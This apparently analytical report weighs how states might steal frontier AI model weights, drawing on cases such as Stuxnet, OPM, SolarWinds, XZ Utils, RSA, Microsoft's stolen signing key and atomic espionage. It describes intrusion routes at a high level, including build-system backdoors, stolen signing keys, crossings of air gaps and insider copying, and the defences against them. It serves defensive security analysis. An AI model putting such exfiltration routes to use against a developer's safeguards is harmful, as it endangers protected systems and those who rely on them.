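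Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the insiders in the Brookings account doubt it. The program was a variant of a common worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007. If they are right, an ordinary worm entered the Pentagon's classified networks without a state directing it, which suggests the networks were poorly separated from the outside. The separation seems to have been better at keeping data in, because the networks' limited outside connections left the program few ways to send anything out.

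The computers controlling the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant were air-gapped, with no connection to the internet. Attackers targeting the plant wrote a program, now known as Stuxnet, that could spread on USB sticks and use several zero-days. It probably reached the plant on a stick or an engineer's laptop, perhaps through Iranian contractors, and press accounts since 2019 have also described a recruited agent. Stuxnet changed how fast the centrifuges spun while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside analysts think Stuxnet had damaged many of them. An early version was circulating by November 2007. A Belarusian security company found a later version in June 2010, after a customer's computer kept restarting. By then it had spread far beyond Natanz. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and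 Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

Stuxnet is the best public evidence that a top-priority operation can cross an air gap. But the attackers wanted to break machines, so they could put all the instructions in the program and needed almost nothing back. The program was about half a megabyte, while a 2-terabyte weights file is 4 million times larger and has to be moved out of the network. Malware can hide stolen data on a USB stick until someone plugs the stick into a connected computer, which may be enough for passwords or a few documents. To steal terabytes, an attacker would more likely need someone to carry out a disk on purpose, or a connection that the defender had left open.

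### Valuable files with weak protection

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, held the background checks on people who had applied for security clearances. These files cover an applicant's finances, health and family, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to recruit or blackmail. According to SecurityWeek, OPM's inspector general had warned since at least 2005 that the agency's systems were highly vulnerable.

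The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to July 2012. OPM learned of a breach in March 2014, when a third party noticed data leaving the agency's network. Its staff watched the intruder for about two months to learn more, during which the intruder copied documents describing the systems that held the background checks. OPM expelled this intruder in May.

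OPM missed a second intruder, who had got in with a contractor's login and stayed through the clean-up, according to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes*. The intruder took the background files by early August 2014 and fingerprint data in March 2015. OPM discovered the theft in April 2015, 16 months after the earliest activity that the congressional committee linked to it. The files covered some 21.5 million people, and the fingerprint data covered 5.6 million. Investigators could not establish everything that was taken, because OPM did not log traffic in and out of its background-check system until March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The committee did not name a culprit, though many officials and experts blame China.

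The OPM breach is therefore poor evidence that a state can beat strong defences. It does suggest that capable intruders are hard to remove. A developer that finds and expels one intruder may still have a second in its network.

In 2016, an employee of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), not a state attacker, took the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA's internal investigation called security in the unit that built the tools "woefully lax". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”*, the unit's development network had no user monitoring, so the agency could not tell how much the employee had taken. Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020) gives a range of 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

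Even 180 gigabytes is about the size of a heavily compressed frontier model, and 34 terabytes would hold several uncompressed ones. One employee carried all of the data out of the CIA, so a file's size gives it little protection when nobody controls or records copying. ASIS International's *Report Says CIA Was More Focused on Cyber Offense* says the agency might never have known about the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the material. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited the same employee would have had no reason to publish it.

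The NSA lost hacking tools too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing them online. Some of the files dated from 2013, so the thief may have had them for three years. Other attackers soon reused the tools, most famously in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017. The public still doesn't know whether the group worked for a state, though many analysts suspect Russia. Nor does it know how the group got the tools, so nobody outside the investigation can say which of the NSA's defences failed.

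### Telephone companies and the FBI

American telephone companies carry politicians' private calls and run the systems police use for court-approved wiretaps. Their commercial networks have millions of customers and much old equipment. In June 2022, a report for the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in these networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

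By then a suspected Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had breached at least nine American telecom providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It got in through flaws in Fortinet security equipment and Cisco routers, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. The intruders targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* says they also compromised federal systems for wiretap requests, and lists a data-centre company, Digital Realty, among the victims. When the campaign became public in late 2024, US officials thought it had been running for one to two years. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her staff had first spotted the group on federal networks.

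Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the 2022 report, Congress could have imposed security standards on the companies in time to prevent the breach. That is possible, but fixing one of the main weaknesses the report described, in the old SS7 system that telephone networks use to route calls, would not alone have kept the hackers out. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

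In 2026, the FBI confirmed a breach of an unclassified system that stored surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The surveillance data showed whom people called and which internet addresses they contacted, but not what they said. The intruders got in through an outside vendor, as hackers had in the SolarWinds attack on federal agencies discovered in 2020. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the FBI noticed unusual activity on 17 February and later classed the breach as a "major incident", a legal category that requires notice to Congress. The FBI did not give details of what the intruders had taken or how long they had been inside. The officials who blamed China spoke anonymously. In an earlier CNN report, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas et al., 2026), a source connected the incident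 to a system for managing wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants.

In both cases, outsiders had to be able to reach sensitive systems, either as customers or as suppliers. A developer that sells access to its model is more like a telephone company than like Natanz, because its customers also need to reach a sensitive system.

### Why these cases give no success rate

None of these cases shows a state copying terabytes over the network from a system that was both isolated and closely monitored. Perhaps no state has managed it, but a state that had would want to keep it secret, and the victim might not know.

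Several of the cases became public through an attacker's mistake or choice. Stuxnet spread too far, while WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers wanted publicity. A spy who copies a file and uses it in private doesn't expose the theft in either way. Victims can also be slow to disclose breaches. The Pentagon kept the 2008 infection classified for two years, and the House committee criticised OPM for not disclosing the breach it found in 2014.

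Skilled attackers also destroy evidence of their intrusions. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that targets American infrastructure, has hidden its most sensitive intrusions behind chains of hacked routers and other devices, which it usually takes apart within hours. In several cases the group also erased or altered its victims' logs, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Researchers at Lumen have followed this relay network since late 2023 and notified hundreds of organisations, but their lead researcher warned that the sightings "should not be interpreted as a complete census", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

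Failed attacks get even less attention, with one useful exception. In August 2026 the FBI, NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber unit) published a timeline of attacks since 2018 by QTFY, a hacking group run by a Chinese contractor with ties to the country's civilian intelligence agency. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes eight of the 23 entries as unsuccessful, including attempts on the Senate and on election systems. Others succeeded, and in May 2024 QTFY took data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors.

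The agencies' timeline is too incomplete to show that QTFY fails about a third of the time. The agencies call it a sample, and some entries record only that the group used an exploit, without giving the result. One of these covers a 2019 attempt on NASA. *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate* (Avcioglu, 2026) explains that the attempt failed because NASA had already fixed the flaw. News coverage can also confuse attempts with break-ins. The headline of CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* counts NASA and the Senate as break-ins, but the article reports that both attempts failed.

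The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. On one day in 2024, QTFY's scanning system processed more than two million scanning and break-in tasks. If each task is an attempt, almost all fail, but if an attempt is a whole campaign against one organisation, the rate could be high. In 2018, QTFY scanned the US Department of Energy's network and failed to get in. Six years later, it used zero-days to break into three of the department's laboratories. Someone could count this as one failure and three successes, or as one long campaign that succeeded.

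The public list reveals little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose states carry out 1,000 serious operations, and consider two possible success rates.

| | 10% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful operations | 100 | 900 |
| Successes that become public | 50 (one in 2) | 50 (one in 18) |
| Failed operations | 900 | 100 |
| Failures that become public | 9 (1%) | 9 (9%) |
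| Success rate on the public list | 85% | 85% |

Newspaper readers would see the same 59 cases in both worlds. They could tell the worlds apart only if they knew how often successes and failures stay hidden, and outsiders don't know that.

The cases still show what is possible. One documented crossing of an air gap proves that air gaps don't always hold, however many other attempts failed. But a developer can't estimate its chance of surviving a top-priority operation by counting famous breaches.

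### Systems with no known breach

There is no public record of a foreign break-in to the system that carries a US president's nuclear orders, or of a theft of the root signing key that computers use to check that an internet domain name's address is genuine. The key's custodians keep it offline in guarded facilities and bring it out for a few ceremonies a year.

In November 2026, hackers breached a system that the CIA and other US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. Officials said the hackers had not reached classified material, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes). The agencies' classified systems generally have no internet connection, whereas analysts who study public information need one, as WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports. A breach confined to the connected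 system is what one would expect if isolation helps. However, the hackers may never have tried to reach the classified systems, and the officials who said classified material was not reached are responsible for protecting it.

The absence of a reported breach is stronger evidence that a system is secure when breaches are more likely to become public. Suppose an observer estimates a 50% chance that a foreign state has broken into a system in the past ten years, then learns that nobody has reported a breach. If 90% of such breaches would have become public by now, the observer should lower the estimate to 9%. If only 30% would have, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

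A clean record is therefore better evidence against sabotage than against theft, because people tend to notice when machines break. A thief would copy the weights, and the originals would keep working as usual on the developer's servers.

Even if the root key and the nuclear system are as secure as they appear, a developer could isolate a model that strictly only if it were retired or unreleased, with no customers using it.

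## How do suppliers and stolen keys let attackers around strong defences?

A developer that isolated its best model from the internet would still need software updates, spare parts and maintenance staff for its servers, and most of these come from other companies. An attacker who controls one of those companies can get in through whatever it supplies.

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how an attacker can break into a software vendor's network and plant malicious code in a product before the vendor sends it to customers. A firewall is little help because it mainly blocks connections that nobody inside asked for, and the customer asked for the update. The customer's computer usually checks the vendor's digital signature before installing anything, but the signature proves only that the vendor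 released the file, and the vendor may not know about the malicious code.

An attacker with a stolen key can get past a similar check. Login systems admit anyone with a valid credential, and whoever holds the key that signs those credentials can make as many as they like.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. About 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers, including many federal agencies and large companies, used Orion in 2020 (Krebs on Security, 2020).

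Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had entered SolarWinds' network by January 2019. SolarWinds never established how they got in, though it narrowed the likely methods to a zero-day flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. The intruders spent at least nine months studying the company. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to SolarWinds' Orion program unnoticed, and in February 2020 they began adding a backdoor, a hidden way into any machine that ran the program.

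The intruders put a tool on Orion's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program, and the tool inserted the backdoor during the build. They left the source code itself alone, so an engineer could have read every line of it without finding the backdoor. SolarWinds offered the altered updates to customers from late March to early June 2020.

After a customer installed the update, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then collected information about the system and tried to send it to the attackers, who used it to choose which customers to pursue. A security company found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the altered updates became available.

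Up to 18,000 customers could have been vulnerable, based on SolarWinds' download records. News reports often gave this as the number of victims, but some of these customers never installed the update, and nobody has published the number who did. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 customers, while the US government counted roughly 100 private companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure, but the two counts are close. By either count, the attackers pursued fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

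That low rate should not reassure a frontier AI developer, because the attackers picked the customers with the most valuable intelligence, and the developer would probably be among them. A state might even target a supplier because the developer uses it, and ignore its other customers.

The backdoor was useless on servers without internet access, because it could not contact the attackers. Customers who ran it only on such servers had installed the attackers' code but lost nothing through it, which is some of the best evidence from a real operation for restricting outgoing connections. An attacker who expected such restrictions would plan for them, though that is harder for a thief than it was for Stuxnet's makers.

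### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. In early 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into two new versions, after contributing to the project for more than two years. Many researchers suspect a state because the operation took such patience, but nobody has publicly identified who was behind the name.

The attackers targeted SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify it to work with another program, systemd, which uses a library from XZ. A company could have reviewed SSH carefully and still missed the backdoor, because it was in software that few people would have connected with logins.

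Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that the code that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public repository, so anyone who inspected the repository would have seen nothing wrong. Checking signatures wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in reply to the first public warning.

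That warning came from Andres Freund, a software engineer, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He had noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, about a month after the first altered version was released. Few versions of Linux had adopted the altered XZ by then, and most of those were pre-release.

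Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher and that he investigated because one step in the backdoor was slow. If the attackers had written more efficient code, the backdoor might have spread to ordinary servers around the world. The discovery depended so much on luck that we can infer little from it about how many similar backdoors nobody has found.

SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. A mismatch should reveal tampering with one build system, but this check would have missed the XZ backdoor if all three environments had started from the same malicious package.

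### The suppliers of a frontier developer

A frontier developer uses ordinary business software like everyone else, and it also has suppliers whose products come much closer to the weights.

| Supplier | What the developer accepts | What an attacker might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | AI chips and the software that controls them | The decrypted weights, because the chips calculate with them |
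| Firmware makers | Software built into servers, disks and network equipment | Control of a machine at a level the operating system may not be able to inspect |
| Cloud companies | Data centres, their staff and often a login system | The servers that hold the weights, or any account that the login system controls |
| Open-source projects | Code that engineers build into their own programs | Whatever those programs can reach, which may include the weights |
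| Contractors | People with accounts, laptops or building passes | Whatever the developer has allowed them to use |
| Evaluators | Outside specialists who test models, sometimes before release | Usually only the model's answers, unless they need deeper access or their own copy |

Tampering with the chips would bring an attacker closest to the weights, but it would require compromising a manufacturer's design, its production or a shipment. Stealing a contractor's password is much easier and usually gives access to much less. A state could start with the password and use what it learns to choose a better target.

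Having many suppliers adds to the risk even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 200 suppliers, and that each year there is a 0.1% chance of someone stealing the weights through any given one. If these risks are independent, the chance of no theft in two years is 67%, well short of the 80 to 90% standard, before counting any other kind of attack. With 50 suppliers, it is 90%. In practice, a state would look for the weakest supplier, so dropping the safest 150 suppliers would reduce the risk very little.

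The developer can also limit what each supplier's product can reach. An open-source library is much less dangerous in the developer's website than in the program that loads the weights.

### RSA and Lockheed Martin

Cryptographic keys resemble model weights more closely than any other secret that states are known to have stolen. In both cases, a great deal depends on one secret that the owner has to keep using, and a thief's copy works as well as the original, which stays where it was.

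In 2011, millions of employees logged in to their companies' networks with SecurID, a small device made by the security company RSA. Every minute or so, it displayed a new number calculated from the time and a secret number called a seed. The employer's server used a copy of the seed to calculate the same number, and anyone who stole the seed could calculate it too.

In March 2011, hackers broke into RSA and copied seeds. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* quotes a Wired article that says they worked for China's People's Liberation Army. RSA had kept its store of seeds almost completely separate from the internet. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021) quotes the same article, which says one internet-connected server was linked to the store through a firewall that allowed no other connections. That link was presumably enough to copy the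 seeds because they are so small.

Two months later, intruders got into the network of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Lockheed called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor", according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). The hackers had to combine the stolen data with other techniques to work out a Lockheed contractor's password.

According to Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin Suffers Massive Cyberattack*, Lockheed said the intruders had not compromised any customer, program or employee personal data. If that is true, the stolen seeds helped the intruders get in, but other defences stopped them before they reached what they wanted. The only public evidence for this is Lockheed's own statement. Lockheed then replaced 45,000 SecurID devices, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of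 Lockheed Hack*, and RSA offered replacements to virtually all its customers.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account and links the group to the Chinese government. It comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Staff there were the first to notice the intrusion.

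When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, the company's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that the mail service accepts instead of a password. The system signs each token with a key so that the mail service can verify it. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and was making its own tokens.

The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens let it open government mailboxes too. With both, the group could have entered almost any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Like the SolarWinds attackers, it used only a small part of its access.

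Microsoft should not have still been accepting the key in 2023. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but ran into delays. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and when that process contributed to a major outage in 2021, the company stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still active.

Microsoft could not establish how or when the group had taken the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key during its creation and that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. In September 2023 the company said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and a snapshot of its memory, containing the key, had ended up on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account.

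Microsoft soon realised that it had not found any snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024. It also lacked the logs that could have shown how the key was stolen. The Board thought this uncertainty was more serious than the loss of the key itself, because a company that doesn't know how an intruder got a secret can't be sure it has blocked the same route. Microsoft also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

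The engineer's account is another example of risk from outside the company. Microsoft bought the engineer's previous employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and then let the engineer connect to its network from a laptop that Storm-0558 had probably already compromised. Microsoft believes this intrusion led to the key's theft but has no direct evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 attack, and that other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked. The case is therefore better evidence that a company with enormous resources can neglect one of its most important secrets for years than that nobody can protect a signing key from a state. If an AI developer's employees log in through a cloud company, an attacker who steals a signing key from that company could get into their accounts without attacking the developer directly.

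### How far the comparison goes

RAND proposes a device for holding weights, modelled on the hardware security module. It would be much harder to build than an ordinary module because a popular model runs on thousands of chips at once. Large cloud companies have a milder form of this problem with their keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not be practical at their scale, and recommends isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible. A developer can apply the same principle to weights even without a perfect device.

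If Microsoft's theory was right, the key left the protected system by accident, in a file that nobody knew contained it. Terabytes of weights are much less likely to leave that way. But a memory snapshot from a server running a model could contain a large part of the weights, so a developer needs to control where these snapshots go.

When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 lost its access and went back to phishing. The cancellation also helped the investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any new attempt to use it had to come from the attackers. A developer can't cancel stolen weights, and may never see anyone use them, because the thief can run them in a private data centre without returning to the developer's systems.

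Some of the Board's advice therefore applies only to the keys that protect the weights. It recommends replacing keys automatically and often, perhaps monthly, and giving each customer a separate key so that one theft exposes less. Developers can't do the same with weights, because retraining a model every month would be far too expensive and every working copy contains all the weights. But they can delete copies they no longer need, which would avoid a mistake like Microsoft's failure to retire an old key.

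The Board's advice on records applies almost unchanged to model weights. It wants cloud companies to log every access to their signing keys, and to keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. For some valuable logs it suggests ten years or more. A developer that logged access to its weights in the same way would be more likely to work out what an intruder had taken, provided the intruder could not alter the logs.

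Both kinds of attack also threaten the hardware that caps outgoing data. Changing the cap should require physical access, because someone with a stolen signing key may be able to forge an administrator's login. The hardware's supplier could also be compromised, but using two devices in a row, from makers that share as few parts and as little software as possible, would force an attacker to compromise both. If each device had a 5% chance of being compromised and the two were independent, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.25%, but a shared component could raise it to nearly 5%.

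## What does espionage against nuclear and weapons programmes show?

States have also stolen weapon designs, which, like model weights, are the product of years of expensive work. The best-documented theft was from the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies had the design by 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in August 1949. Historians still disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet programme.

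### How the Manhattan Project guarded its secrets

About 200,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project. Many did not know they were helping to make a bomb, because the project told them only what their jobs required. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, only a few hundred people knew enough to give the Soviet Union wide-ranging, vital information.

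Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, made an exception for its scientists, giving them much broader access than technicians. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs could attend technical meetings across the laboratory and knew something about the work of every major part of it.

Fuchs was German-born and came to the project with the British delegation. The British government knew by 1941 that the Gestapo had named him as a communist, but had no way to check the claim. It vouched for him, and the Americans accepted its word because Britain was a sovereign ally. The FBI was not responsible for vetting the project's staff until 1947. The army's security officers also had to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan, which meant watching every employee instead of concentrating on the few hundred who knew most.

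These measures did hinder Soviet intelligence. According to an oral history from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Soviet officers failed for several years to make contact with any of the people Moscow had first named as targets. For a time, most of what Moscow knew about the American project came from Britain, which was exchanging information with the United States.

None of the known spies broke in by force. Fuchs had a reputation for following security rules carefully, and he avoided talking about politics. Money was not his main motive, so screening employees for debt would have missed him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that vetting people matters more than physical barriers or document controls.

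### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Fuchs contacted a Soviet agent himself after learning what his wartime work was for. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the much more common kind, and he passed on extensive written data about it. The Americans had built three plants using different methods before they found that gaseous diffusion was far superior, so Fuchs could spare the Soviet Union some expensive mistakes.

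Fuchs moved to Los Alamos that August. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Fuchs told the Soviet Union about plutonium's tendency to split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium, so they could not have measured this themselves. Fuchs also described in detail the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, told Holloway that the Soviets copied this design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

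Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet intelligence separately in late 1944. He described implosion, the technique of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing the metal with explosives. Moscow could therefore compare two independent accounts.

American codebreakers later found Hall in Soviet cables under the code name MLAD, but he was never prosecuted, and the public learned of the cables only in 1995. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1951 study does not list him among the spies, nor does it list Oscar Seborer, an army technician at Los Alamos whom historians identified in 2019. Carr thinks Seborer's information was minor compared with Fuchs's. Even so, the official account of who had spied on the project was still incomplete almost 70 years later.

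### How much time did the spies save?

American estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme mostly fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with saving one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four people saved the programme at least 18 months, though it had no proof that one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that a larger group of spies saved about two years, "according to some estimates".

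The congressional committee reached its figure by asking how much faster the American project would have gone if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. But the United States already had a supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, so a lack of knowledge may have held it back more than a lack of materials. For the Soviet Union, materials were the greater constraint, because in August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough uranium.

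A country can work on the design and the materials at the same time, and the bomb is ready when the slower of the two is finished. As an invented example, suppose a country needs four years to produce plutonium and five to design a bomb without spying. If spying cuts the design work to two years, the country still has to wait four years for the plutonium, so it gets the bomb only one year earlier despite saving three years of design work.

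There is good evidence that the supply of materials limited the speed of the Soviet bomb project. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, argues that a government decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because there was no uranium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany after the war, which by their own estimate saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. The uranium oxide may therefore have saved almost as much time on the reactor as espionage, by some estimates, saved on the whole bomb.

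The first plutonium production reactor then had to shut down for a year. Even with Fuchs's data on gaseous diffusion, the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By that year more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them in mining and construction. The speed of the first Soviet bomb alarmed Americans, but it came two years after the original target of 1947.

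The estimates also differ because many of the people who built the bomb did not know which ideas were stolen. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had to hide his source. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues, some of whom came to admire his intuition, then did the work independently.

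After the Soviet Union collapsed, physicists and former intelligence officers argued over who deserved credit for the first Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies, not physicists, were responsible for it. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Khariton also wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the time espionage saved, though the shortage of uranium makes the lower end more likely.

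### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union information about the hydrogen bomb, but the design he described did not work. In 1948 he passed on ideas from a secret 1946 conference at Los Alamos. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that later calculations had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes his view that the Soviet Union would have wasted a lot of effort if it had followed Fuchs's information.

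The United States found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists learned the design's central principle by analysing the fallout. Documents released since they wrote make this unlikely. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet officials were not sure the 1952 test had been of a hydrogen bomb. In November 1955, just before the Soviet Union tested a similar design, its leading scientists wrote to the political leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same idea.

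The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb with the help of spies. It took only three to match the hydrogen bomb, even though the Americans seem to have kept that design secret. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had the laboratories, reactors and experienced staff it had lacked in 1945. A rival could also catch up with an AI developer through its own research, without stealing the developer's weights.

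### The W88 and the F-35

The W88 is a compact American nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1995 a man gave US officials a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained secret details of the warhead. The Cox Report, which a committee of the House of Representatives published in 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the W88 and six other warheads, and that this put China's design knowledge on a par with America's. The report also noted the CIA's conclusion that Chinese intelligence had directed the man. Nobody has publicly established why China would have wanted to reveal the theft.

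US intelligence agencies were more cautious in their own damage assessment that year. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons. But they could not tell how much of China's knowledge came from spying and how much from publications, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research. They also did not know whether China had any blueprints. Specialists assembled by Stanford University later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions.

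Even with a blueprint, China would have had to manufacture the parts, test the warhead and build a missile to carry it. It stopped nuclear testing in 1996. The 1999 damage assessment found that China's spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed nuclear force. The DF-31, a missile that American analysts had expected to carry a new, smaller warhead, entered service around 2006, about 18 years after the date on the document. China may not have been in a hurry, so the work might have been possible in less time.

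The investigation led to charges against Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never accused him in court of giving China the W88 design. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information. He had copied weapons-simulation files from a classified network onto portable tapes, mostly in 1993 and 1994, and investigators did not discover this until 1999. There is no public evidence that he gave the files to anyone, but the case shows that someone with a security clearance could copy files off a classified network without anyone noticing for years.

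Thieves took far more data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes about its design and electronics, partly through contractors' networks. They encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was missing. The most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection, and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no loss of classified information. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other equipment from a small Australian contractor with very weak security.

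The intruders took several terabytes, as much data as the weights of a frontier model. They apparently got it out over ordinary networks, whereas an employee had carried a similar amount out of the CIA.

American officials suspected China, which denied involvement. A Chinese stealth fighter that resembles the F-35 first flew in 2012, using Russian engines. China displayed a more developed version, the J-35A, in November 2024, more than 15 years after the reported theft. The resemblance doesn't prove that Chinese engineers used the stolen files. If they did, they still had to develop engines, radar-absorbing materials and a lot of software, and build a factory to mass-produce the aircraft. But the files could have been useful much sooner for working out how to detect or shoot down an F-35.

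### Secrets kept from one enemy and lost to another

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, including German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. Thousands of people worked on it, mainly at Bletchley Park. Commanders who used it often needed a cover story. They might send a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had already located from decrypts, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed. German investigators repeatedly questioned Enigma's security, but never concluded that the Allies were reading it on a large scale. The British government kept Ultra secret from the public until 1974.

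Moscow knew much earlier because John Cairncross, a British civil servant who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypts to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany, so it had good reason to keep the secret too. Cairncross confessed to Britain's security service in the 1960s, but the public did not learn that he was the "fifth man" in the Cambridge spy ring until 1990, as Pruitt recounts.

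The atomic bomb followed the same pattern. In 1941 a British scientific committee, MAUD, concluded that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Cairncross passed its report to Moscow that year, according to Holloway's account for the Atomic Heritage Foundation, but Germany never got it. In August 1945, German physicists whom the British were holding and secretly recording heard about Hiroshima on the radio, and Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Germany had surrendered in May, so the secret had been kept from it for as long as necessary.

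Soviet leaders made little use of the MAUD report at first. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and German troops were advancing on Moscow. Stalin did not order a project until September 1942.

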